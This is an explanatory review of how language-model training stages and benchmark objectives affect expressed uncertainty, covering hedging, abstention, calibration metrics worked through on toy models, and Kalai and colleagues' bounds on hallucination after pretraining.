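# How training data curation and answer-seeking objectives affect language models' expression of uncertainty

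## How language models are trained and how they show uncertainty

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek build their replies by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Nothing in this procedure makes a false reply look different from a true one. Whether a reply expresses doubt depends largely on the text that developers choose for training and the kinds of answers they reward.

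A little-known person's birthday is a useful test case because nobody can work it out from other facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of first author Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to give a date only if the date was known. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

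A chatbot could answer that question with a bare date, "3 July". It could add a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens a claim, as in "Probably 3 July". It could include a stated confidence, as in "3 July, and I am about 5% sure". Or it could reply "I don't know", which is an abstention. All of these except the bare date contain expressed uncertainty, which is wording that tells the reader something about how likely the answer is to be wrong. A chatbot can also give a vaguer answer. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", which is much less likely to be wrong and still somewhat useful.

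Numerical expressions of uncertainty are easier to study than verbal hedges because a researcher can compare "5%" with the record of outcomes but must first decide what "probably" means. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), most research has looked at numbers, and work on verbal hedges has tended to reduce them to single marker words. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) attempts a finer-grained approach. For each question in its dataset, a language model wrote 50 sentences around one known answer, ten at each of five levels from high confidence to declining to reply, and people then annotated the sentences.

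What counts as abstention is also unclear. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024), a survey of the subject, treats it as a spectrum that includes partial abstentions such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...". *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025), a collection of 20 test datasets, counts a reply as an abstention if it communicates uncertainty or caveats instead of answering directly. A stricter definition would give lower abstention rates for the same replies, so figures from different papers are rarely comparable. The survey also covers refusals of harmful requests, which are separate from uncertainty.

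The word "hallucination" has a wide and a narrow definition. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements generated by language models. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use the word only for plausible falsehoods that are also confident. If a model answers "Probably 3 July" and the date is wrong, the answer is a hallucination under the wide definition, but it is not a confident error, meaning a wrong answer without any sign of doubt. Telling hedged errors from confident ones can take some care. When Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, all three gave wrong answers. ChatGPT first said that the letters can mean different things in different contexts, then offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of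 the most common meanings. Its caveat concerns the ambiguity of the letters and doesn't indicate that the expansion itself might be false, so the answer is still a confident error.

### Internal and expressed uncertainty

Internal uncertainty is what a model's own probabilities imply about its chance of being wrong. Researchers can read it from the probabilities directly. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it:

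p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Researchers can also estimate a model's uncertainty by asking it the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. This works even when a company does not reveal its model's probabilities. It also works better than reading those probabilities when an answer has several wordings, such as "3 July" and "July 3rd", because the probability is split among them.

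DeepSeek gave three different dates in three attempts, which suggests that the model had spread its probability over many dates. Each reply contained only one date drawn from that spread, so a user who asked once would have seen no sign of uncertainty. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) describe a common pattern, found even in strong models, in which repeated queries produce different answers but the replies contain either no hedges or hedges that do not reflect the differences.

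One explanation is that predicting text does not by itself teach a model to express doubt. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, tested this by training a small model from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, with no further training in how to answer. They then measured its perplexity, a number that rises as a text becomes less probable under the model, on three sets of 92 prompts about history. Perplexity clearly separated the real from the invented, averaging 31 for real events, 75 for invented events and 133 for real figures with an invented action attached. Part of the gap may reflect familiar phrasing, since one phrase from a real event occurred 40 times in the training text, while none of the phrases the researchers checked from invented events occurred there.

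In the model's generated text, expressions such as "not known" appeared at a rate of 3.5% on unfamiliar questions and 8.3% on familiar ones, the reverse of what useful hedging would produce. The researchers attribute this to a literary convention. In classical texts, an official says "This foolish minister does not know" and then answers in detail, and the model reproduced the formula when a question resembled such a scene. They call the difference only suggestive because it rests on seven snapshots of one training run. The evidence for the absence of useful hedging is stronger, since it held in all eight models they tested, in three languages. Those models are tiny by current standards (the largest has 1.56 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets), so a far larger model might behave differently after the same kind of training.

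The minister's formula also shows that a speaker can express uncertainty without being uncertain. This is a problem because readers take such phrases seriously. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues with 404 participants, in which first-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but...") made people less inclined to agree with a system and more accurate in their own answers. The impersonal "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

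Fully trained models do abstain, but their internal signal for abstaining is often too weak to prevent an answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters at the moment before the first word of a reply. The researchers calculated a margin by subtracting the score of the most likely token that would begin an abstention from the score of the most likely token that would begin an answer. A positive margin favours answering, and the sign of the margin matched the actual reply in about 98% of cases. For a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the margin was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time. Yet it was still positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% between models. The researchers also found components in the networks' earlier layers that promote answering,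 and components in later layers that counteract this effect, often too weakly to reverse it.

Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning may state doubt explicitly. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two such models from early 2025 expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models failed to abstain even when they had internal signs that a problem was unsolvable.

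It would be a mistake, though, to treat internal uncertainty as the truth about a model's reliability. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it returned 2 or 3 every time, and the right answer is 1. The answers were fairly consistent and all of them were wrong. A reply can therefore match the model's internal state and still mislead. *MetaFaith* (2025) gives a formula for the match itself. It splits a reply into N assertions and compares the decisiveness of the wording of each one (dec) with the model's internal confidence in it (conf), both on a scale from 0 to 1:

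faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |dec − conf|

An unhedged answer of "3 July" has a decisiveness of 1. If the model's internal confidence in that date is 0.1, the answer scores only 0.1, while a heavily hedged version could score close to 1. This score does not depend on the person's actual birthday. Calibration does depend on the facts, because it is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

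### Reasons to abstain

"I don't know" can be the right reply for different reasons. The model may lack a fact that other people know, such as Kalai's birthday, which Kalai's friends could supply. The question may be ambiguous, like "When is Adam's birthday?", or rest on a false premise, like a question about the birthday of someone who never existed. Or nobody may know the answer, as with the birthday of a medieval stonemason who left no record.

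*AbstentionBench* uses a finer division into six scenarios, which fit fairly easily into the division used here. Questions about events after the end of the training text belong with missing facts. False premises, missing context and unclear intent are faults in the question. One example of missing context is a question about how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without the dog's weight. Questions with no agreed answer and questions that depend on personal opinion belong with those that have no single answer.

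The distinction matters for training because whether a fact is missing depends on the model. A developer can label the dog question unanswerable once for all models. But whether "I don't know" is the right reply to a question about Kalai's birthday depends on what the model has learned, so the right label may change with the next version. The distinction also limits what some experiments show. The unanswerable questions in the study by Nguyen and colleagues had no definite answer or lacked the necessary context, so the 27% figure does not directly measure how often a model answers when it hasn't learned a fact.

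How someone phrases a question can matter as much as its type. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on concepts that do not exist. The models hallucinated 16.2% of the time when asked whether a concept existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. The second question presupposes that the concept has a meaning, and the models often answered as if it did. Models that abstained more on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. Any method that raises abstention therefore has to account for over-abstention, which is declining a question that the model could have answered correctly.

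### The stages of training

Training adjusts a model's parameters in several stages, each with its own data and goal. Most companies publish little about their training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The family is a convenient example because the institute released the data, code and intermediate versions.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers assemble a very large body of text (up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3) and adjust the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next at each point. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) expresses this objective as maximising the sum of log P(xₜ | x₍<t₎), where xₜ is the next token and x₍<t₎ is everything before it. OpenAI points out that the text has no true-or-false labels, so a wrong birthday in a fluent sentence counts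 as much as a right one. Many developers now add a shorter round, called midtraining, on more selective text, which for Olmo 3 meant 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering.

Supervised fine-tuning turns a model that continues text into one that responds to requests. Developers supply prompts with example answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers. The loss function is the same as in pretraining, except that it is computed only on the answer's tokens.

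Language models can learn human preferences from comparisons between answers. In the standard method, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the fine-tuned model writes several answers to a prompt, people rank them, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. Developers then train the fine-tuned model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on the preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

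Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces the human judge with a program. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a coding task, the program checks the outcome, and training makes successful attempts more likely. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. *What Broke & Why* (2026) stresses that this method can reinforce only attempts that the model already makes, so if a model never produces "I don't know" during this stage, rewarding that answer can have no effect.

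Developers also use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, to choose between versions of a model throughout its development. The Olmo team built a suite of benchmarks to guide decisions during pretraining and midtraining. Kalai and colleagues argue that models are in practice optimised for benchmark scores, because even though no single training step uses the scores, developers use them to choose data, architecture and algorithms.

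Companies don't always follow this sequence. They repeat the preference stage as new data comes in, and *What Broke & Why* notes that developers often skip it when they train models to reason or work as agents.

Data curation and answer-seeking objectives influence expressed uncertainty throughout these stages. Data curation is choosing, filtering, deduplicating, rewriting or labelling the text that a model learns from. An answer-seeking objective is a training reward or test score that gives credit for a correct answer and no more credit for an abstention than for a wrong answer.

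| Stage | Data curation | Answer-seeking objective |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Which documents to keep, and how often each fact appears | None: the goal is to predict the text, including any "I don't know" in it |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Whether the example answers ever hedge or abstain | None in the formula, but examples that always answer teach answering |
| Human preferences | Which pairs of answers people compare, and who judges them | Depends on whether the judges favour a confident guess over an abstention |
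| Checkable answers | Which problems to include, and whether any are unsolvable | Present whenever an abstention earns the same zero as an error |
| Benchmark selection | Which test questions to use | Present in most popular benchmarks, which mark an abstention as wrong |

The birthday question shows why the last two rows matter so much. A blind guess at the date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, whereas an answer-seeking objective gives no credit for "I don't know."

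## Measuring whether stated confidence matches accuracy

One answer cannot show whether a model is calibrated. If a chatbot answers "3 July" with 5% confidence and the date is wrong, 5% may still have been the right confidence. Researchers therefore ask a model many questions and record its confidence cᵢ in each answer, from 0 to 1, and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

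Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 60 right. Model A always states 90% confidence, and Model B always states 60%. Model C states 90% on 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 15% on the other 40, of which 6 are right. Model C is the most useful because it states low confidence on 34 of its 40 errors, but some common metrics don't capture this.

| Metric | Model A | Model B | Model C |
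|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.105 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.875 |
| Accuracy on the 60 most confident answers, breaking ties at random | 60% | 60% | 90% |

### Calibration error and the Brier score

A reliability diagram sorts answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. The points of a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Model A is overconfident, so its single point, at 90% confidence and 60% accuracy, lies below the diagonal. Model B's one point and Model C's two points lie on the diagonal.

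Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here bin m holds nₘ of the n answers, with accuracy accₘ and average confidence confₘ. Most researchers use ten bins of equal width. All of Model A's answers fall into one bin, so its ECE is |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30.

Models B and C both get a perfect ECE because the metric doesn't measure whether confidence differs between right and wrong answers. Errors can also cancel inside a bin. For example, a bin might hold 20 answers at 61% confidence, all right, and 20 at 69% confidence, of which only 6 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 65%, so the ECE for these 40 answers is 0 even though the more confident answers are much less accurate. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) uses adaptive bins that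 each hold the same number of answers. This suits models whose confidences fall within a narrow range, but errors can still cancel within a bin.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Model A scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 on each right answer and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 on each wrong one, for an average of 0.33. Lower scores are better, so Model A does worse than a model that always states 50%, which would score 0.25 while giving no information about which answers are right. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability of being right. Some developers therefore use it as a training reward.

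A standard decomposition shows why the three scores differ. If a is overall accuracy and the answers are in groups with the same stated confidence, then:

Brier score = calibration gap + a(1 − a) − separation

The calibration gap is the average squared difference between a group's confidence and its accuracy. Separation is the average squared difference between a group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, a. All three models have 60% accuracy, so a(1 − a) is 0.24 for each. Model A's calibration gap adds 0.09 to this, Model B's adds nothing, and Model C's separation subtracts 0.135.

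The middle term makes Brier scores hard to compare between models of different accuracy. A model that got 95% of its answers right and always stated 95% confidence would score 0.0475. That is better than Model C's score, even though the constant 95% doesn't help a user find the errors.

### Ranking answers and choosing when to abstain

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model C's 60 right and 40 wrong answers form 2,400 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,836 of them and the same confidence in 528, so the AUROC is (1,836 + 264) / 2,400 = 0.875. For Models A and B, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, the level expected by chance.

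AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it cannot show whether they are too high or too low. If Model C divided all its confidences by ten, stating 9% and 1.5% instead of 90% and 15%, its AUROC would stay at 0.875 while its ECE would rise from 0 to 0.54.

The order in which confidence ranks a model's answers matters most when the model may abstain. A developer can have the model answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and coverage is the share of questions it then answers. With a threshold of 50%, Model C has 60% coverage and 90% accuracy, but it over-abstains on the 6 questions that it would have got right at 15% confidence. Models A and B still answer every question at that threshold. Plotting accuracy against coverage for every threshold shows the trade-off between them. Researchers often summarise it as AURC (area under the risk–coverage curve), which is the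 average error rate as answers are added from most to least confident. AURC is about 0.17 for Model C and 0.40 for the other two. The best threshold also depends on how serious an error is, which none of these metrics measures.

Evaluators also have to decide how to score a model's own abstentions. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* counts them as zero confidence for AUROC but excludes them from ECE, so ECE covers only the questions the model answered.

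Test format also affects measured calibration. Kissling and colleagues gave models a fixed list of candidate answers and found that calibration error generally fell as the list grew, especially for small models. Calibration error was much higher on a dataset with four options per question than on their main dataset. When they cut the main dataset to five options, models with similar accuracy had nearly the same calibration error on both. An ECE from a four-option test is therefore weak evidence of the same model's calibration on open-ended questions.

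### Reading confidence from a model

All these metrics need a confidence figure, which researchers can get in several ways. The most direct way is to use the probabilities the model assigns to the answer's tokens. Because the product of these probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer, many studies take the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product for an answer of n tokens. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D.

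*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) tested whether models could judge their own answers. The researchers had a model propose an answer, then asked it whether that answer was true. They used the probability it assigned to the token "True" as its confidence, a measure called P(True). In larger models, P(True) tracked accuracy fairly well. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question correctly before proposing an answer. This worked well on familiar tasks, but the predictions were less well calibrated on new ones.

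P(True) has done worse in some recent tests. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* applied it to two large open models from 2025 on three sets of factual questions. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.66 for Qwen3-235B and 0.49 to 0.56 for gpt-oss-120b, where 0.5 is chance. Both were fully trained chat models, whereas the 2022 work dealt mainly with pretrained ones, so the results do not contradict each other.

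*MetaFaith* measures agreement over repeated samples by drawing 20 further replies and asking a judge model whether each one supports the original assertion. A reply that supports it counts as 0, an unclear one as 0.5 and an inconsistent one as 1. Confidence is 1 minus the average score. A related method, semantic uncertainty, groups the replies by meaning and measures how widely they spread.

Kissling and colleagues reworded each statement five times. For Qwen3.5-9B, using the share of wordings that produced the same answer as the confidence estimate gave a Brier score of 0.153, barely better than the 0.155 from a single wording's probability. Averaging the chosen answer's probability over the five wordings, and counting it as zero wherever the model chose another answer, gave 0.095. The share alone doesn't show whether the model preferred an answer narrowly or by a wide margin.

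A researcher can also ask a model to state its confidence as a number. If the model reasons before answering, a number given before the reasoning estimates whether it can solve the question, while one given afterwards estimates whether its particular answer is right (*CALIBER*, 2026). Many small models behave like Model A when asked. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work in which chat models of 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong.

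The last method is to read the hedges in an ordinary reply and convert them to numbers. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* compared this with other methods on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models often get wrong. Each cell in the table below gives ECE, then AUROC.

| Model | Hedges, no instruction | Hedges, told to hedge when unsure | Stated number | Semantic uncertainty |
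|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 / 0.50 | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.72 | not reported |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 / 0.76 | 0.34 / 0.81 | 0.29 / 0.81 | 0.26 / 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 / 0.62 | 0.20 / 0.82 | 0.49 / 0.49 | not reported |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.73 / 0.50 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.71 | 0.22 / 0.82 |

The best method depends on the model. A simple instruction to hedge made Claude Sonnet 4's wording far more informative than its stated numbers, but it hardly changed GPT-5's wording. When GPT-5 reasoned for about 1,000 tokens before answering, its hedges improved with and without the instruction.

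Other comparisons give different rankings. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) tested multiple-choice questions in seven languages and found that token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement over samples, hedges and stated numbers. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, improved the calibration of hedges and stated numbers. It made token probabilities and agreement worse calibrated, though better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Claims that later training "harms calibration", as it did for GPT-4's token probabilities, should therefore specify which measure of confidence is meant.

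*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 hard science questions and found that agreement among sampled answers correlated best with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True)). But stated confidence had a better AURC (0.30 against 0.44). All the differences were within wide margins of error, so this test cannot establish how the three measures rank.

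Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each model's answers and stated confidences fixed and varied only the text preceding the answer when they read its token probabilities. Across 20 combinations of five open models and four datasets, the token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.57 after a bare question and 0.76 after the prompt that had produced the answers, compared with 0.70 for the stated confidences. Changing the preceding text also reversed which signal had the better ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations. Using a different method to estimate ECE moved the gap between the two signals by at most 0.027.

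The average token probability also rose from 0.15 to 0.73 between those two contexts. An abstention threshold set in one context would produce a very different abstention rate in the other. Most of the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, but the shift also appeared in four larger ones with up to 72 billion.

Kim and Kang then supplied the answers themselves and asked the models only for a probability. The models gave a correct answer just 0.056 more confidence than another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question. They gave the correct answer less confidence in 22% of pairs and the same confidence in 46%. Wording had a larger effect. When an answer had several correct spellings, the models gave the dataset's standard form 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative listed. These models' stated confidence seems to depend partly on how familiar an answer looks.

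### Turning hedges into probabilities

Early work converted hedges to numbers using short lists of phrases and their average survey ratings. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* instead uses 10,000 whole sentences from its dataset, each rated from 0 to 100 by five people, and trains a small language model to predict the ratings. The model's mean squared error on the test sentences was 51 (a typical error of about 7 points), compared with 183 (about 14 points) for GPT-5 when asked for a rating directly.

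Those figures may make the task look easier than it is. To remove careless ratings, the researchers kept only those within one standard deviation of the average that reliable raters gave at the same confidence level. This left 12,762 of 50,000 ratings. The filter must have removed some real disagreement along with the mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

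Readers interpret the same hedge differently, partly because hedges are vague and depend on context, and partly because languages have different norms. Terranova and colleagues showed 80 answers with varying confidence to ten native speakers of each of seven languages, and asked for the lowest and highest probability that the wording suggested. The average range was 39% to 61% in English, 47% to 69% in Italian and 34% to 60% in Japanese. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to the least certain phrases, and Japanese speakers gave lower values to the most certain ones.

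Each group read phrases in its own language, so the phrases themselves may account for some of these differences. The groups were also small, and the Hindi group had only seven people after the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks. Still, a developer who translates an English hedge word for word cannot assume that it will convey the same confidence.

Readers assign different probabilities to the same hedge, so *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents each hedge as a distribution over those probabilities. It uses a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose mean gives the typical reading and whose narrowness shows how closely readers agree. The method estimates the confidence behind a reply and corrects that estimate using questions with known answers. It then looks up hedges with a similar distribution and has a language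 model rewrite the reply with them. Across five open models, this reduced calibration error by up to 58% on the kinds of questions used for the correction. However, three small language models stood in for the human readers, so we don't yet know how much people would benefit.

Training can also change a model's default wording. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 8,000 replies whose hedges matched the model's own semantic uncertainty. On NQ-Open, a separate question set, the ECE of its hedges fell from 0.44 to 0.28 and their AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73. The gains were much smaller on SimpleQA, the source of the training questions, where ECE fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

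### Consistency across subjects

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people and still be informative if it always used the word at the same level of confidence, because a user or a program could learn what that level was. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* with seven models and seven datasets, including medical, legal and mathematical questions. They calculated how often a model was right when it used each hedge (an "epistemic marker" in the literature) and used that accuracy as the hedge's confidence value on new questions.

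The values assigned to the hedges worked fairly well within a dataset, where the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 8%. When the researchers applied values from one dataset to another, the average rose to 18%, slightly worse than the 17% for numbers that the models stated directly. The order of the hedges also changed between datasets, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order every time. A phrase such as "fairly certain" could therefore accompany relatively accurate answers on one subject and relatively inaccurate answers on another.

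Accuracy changes with question difficulty, so this result might reflect harder datasets rather than erratic wording. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, avoided part of this problem by comparing hedges with internal confidence, measured by agreement across samples, in 13 models on 11 datasets. For GPT-5, the internal confidence associated with a hedge predicted the confidence of new sentences to within 0.11 on the same dataset and 0.26 on a different one. Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges all corresponded to similar levels of internal confidence, so they conveyed little information.

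The order of the hedges looked much more stable in this study, with rank correlations of at least 0.68 for most models. But the researchers had counted "no hedge" as one of the markers. When they removed it, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. These models distinguished between hedging and not hedging, but not reliably between one hedge and another, so users can infer little from whether a reply says "probably" or "I think". GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among the strongest models in the study, are no longer their developers' newest.

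### Scoring faithfulness

*MetaFaith* measures faithfulness by comparing how decisively a reply is worded with the model's internal confidence. If researchers simply average this measure over a dataset, a model that is internally confident about most questions can score well without ever hedging. The study therefore uses conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), which sorts replies into ten bins by internal confidence, averages faithfulness within each bin, and then averages the bins with equal weight.

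A model that never hedges, however uncertain it is, has a cMFG of about 0.5, because its faithfulness in each bin equals its internal confidence there and the score averages over bins from 0 to 1.

*MetaFaith* tested 16 models on ten datasets and used another language model to judge decisiveness. The judge's ratings correlated at about 0.67 with human ratings of the same hedges, so small differences in cMFG mean little. Without any instruction about uncertainty, the models had average cMFG scores between 0.36 and 0.54. With the best of several simple instructions for each dataset, the averages were between 0.50 and 0.62. Newer models have not moved far beyond this range. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for current leading models.

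*MetaFaith* also tests longer prompts that describe the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and give examples of hedges. On one dataset, these raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75. A version with only the hedging part reached about 0.69, so most of that gain came from the more detailed advice on hedging. People preferred replies produced with the longer prompts to those from a simple instruction in 83% of comparisons.

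Liu and Cohan found that a similar prompt did not make individual hedges more distinct. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the relative spread of internal confidence between hedges narrowed from 0.22 to 0.15. The prompt can make a model's overall tone fit its uncertainty better, but a reader still learns little from which hedge the model chooses.

Better faithfulness does not guarantee better calibration. In most of the models that *MetaFaith* tested, faithfulness (measured by cMFG) was only weakly or moderately related to calibration (measured by ECE and the Brier score). Two established calibration methods reduced cMFG from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29 across four models and four datasets. A developer who wants hedges to reflect both the model's internal state and its chance of being right has to measure the two separately.

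## Rare facts, duplicate removal and errors after pretraining

A pretrained model can write false statements even if every sentence in its training text is true. If that text never gives Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, the model best predicts the words after "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" by spreading probability across the days of the year, but a date sampled from that distribution will almost certainly be wrong.

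*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) illustrates the conflict between prediction and truth with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but a program that makes up whole sentences of this kind will nearly always write something untrue.

A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only reprints true training documents. But both predict new text badly, and pretraining optimises prediction. Kalai and colleagues therefore asked how many errors a model must make if it predicts well after training on a finite amount of text.

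### Using a model as a validity classifier

Their argument, which appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026, links writing valid text to the simpler task of recognising it. It starts from a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts (V) and errors (E). The training text follows a distribution p that gives every error zero probability. The trained model has a distribution p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E.

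The next step is a test with yes-or-no answers. Half of its items are valid texts that come from p, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. The model can take this test without further training. It labels a text x valid if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise labels it an error. If err_IIV (for "is it valid?") is the share of items that it labels wrongly, then, as Kalai and colleagues prove:

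err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the gap between the total probabilities that p̂ and p give to the texts above the threshold.

The factor of 2 comes from the test's equal halves. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the model labels an error valid, p̂ assigns it a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates it more than twice as often as it appears in the test. The other mistake is labeling a valid text an error because its probability is too low. If such texts make up 30% of the training distribution, they make up 15% of the test. Unless δ is large, the model also assigns about 30% of its probability to texts that don't exceed the 1/|E| threshold. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest goes to errors.

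The bound can be nearly exact, even for a single unknown birthday. If p always gives the true date and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, every date is just below the threshold of 1/364. The model therefore labels every date an error and gets exactly half the test wrong. No text is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 and the model's real error rate is 364/365, both about 99.73%. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. The bound allows this because the model would put all its probability on a reply that never occurs in the training text, so δ would be 1.

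### Calibration over texts

The bound matters only if δ is small after pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues explain why it should be. If the texts above the threshold make up 70% of the training distribution but the model gives them only 60%, multiplying their probabilities by a factor slightly above 1, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1, would lower the training loss. The slope of the loss with respect to that factor, measured at 1, equals δ in magnitude, so δ is 0 when the loss is at a minimum. The argument requires that the model can make this adjustment and that training gets close to a minimum.

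A small δ means that a model would write certain texts about as often as they occur in the training distribution. This is a form of calibration, but it differs from the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Kalai and Vempala define a stricter version, in which the pieces of information that a model generates with probability z must, on average, occur with probability z in real text.

Neither version depends on how the model expresses uncertainty in words. A pretrained model could write "Kalai was definitely born on 3 July" even if its δ were 0, and a chatbot with a large δ could state confidences that match its accuracy perfectly. So the title of Kalai and Vempala's paper does not mean that accurate stated confidence causes hallucinations.

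Later training can also move a model away from this kind of calibration, so under this argument hallucination is inevitable only for models that have just been pretrained. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". This system would never hallucinate, but it would be poorly calibrated in this sense, with a large δ.

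Miscalibration alone does not prevent hallucination, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that a model that gives any probability to statements outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. Their result uses Kalai and Vempala's framework, which assumes that true statements are a tiny share of all plausible ones and that a model cannot tell which unseen statements are true. Under these assumptions, more training data cannot eliminate hallucination while the model keeps making new statements.

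### The singleton bound

The classifier does worst on facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn to recognise misspellings, but it can't work out Kalai's birthday from other people's. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from a simple count of the training data. They assume that each question has one correct answer, which can be written in only one way. That answer is equally likely to be any of the possible answers and is unrelated to the answers to other questions. They also assume that the training examples are true and independent, and that they come from the same distribution as the questions the model later faces. "I don't know" counts as valid and may appear in the training text.

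Most of these assumptions make the model's task easier. The error rate would probably be higher if the text contained mistakes, if each fact appeared in several wordings, or if the questions were unfamiliar. Assuming that the facts follow no pattern makes the task harder, because a model can use patterns to guess better than chance, for example about the lunch of someone who eats the same thing every day.

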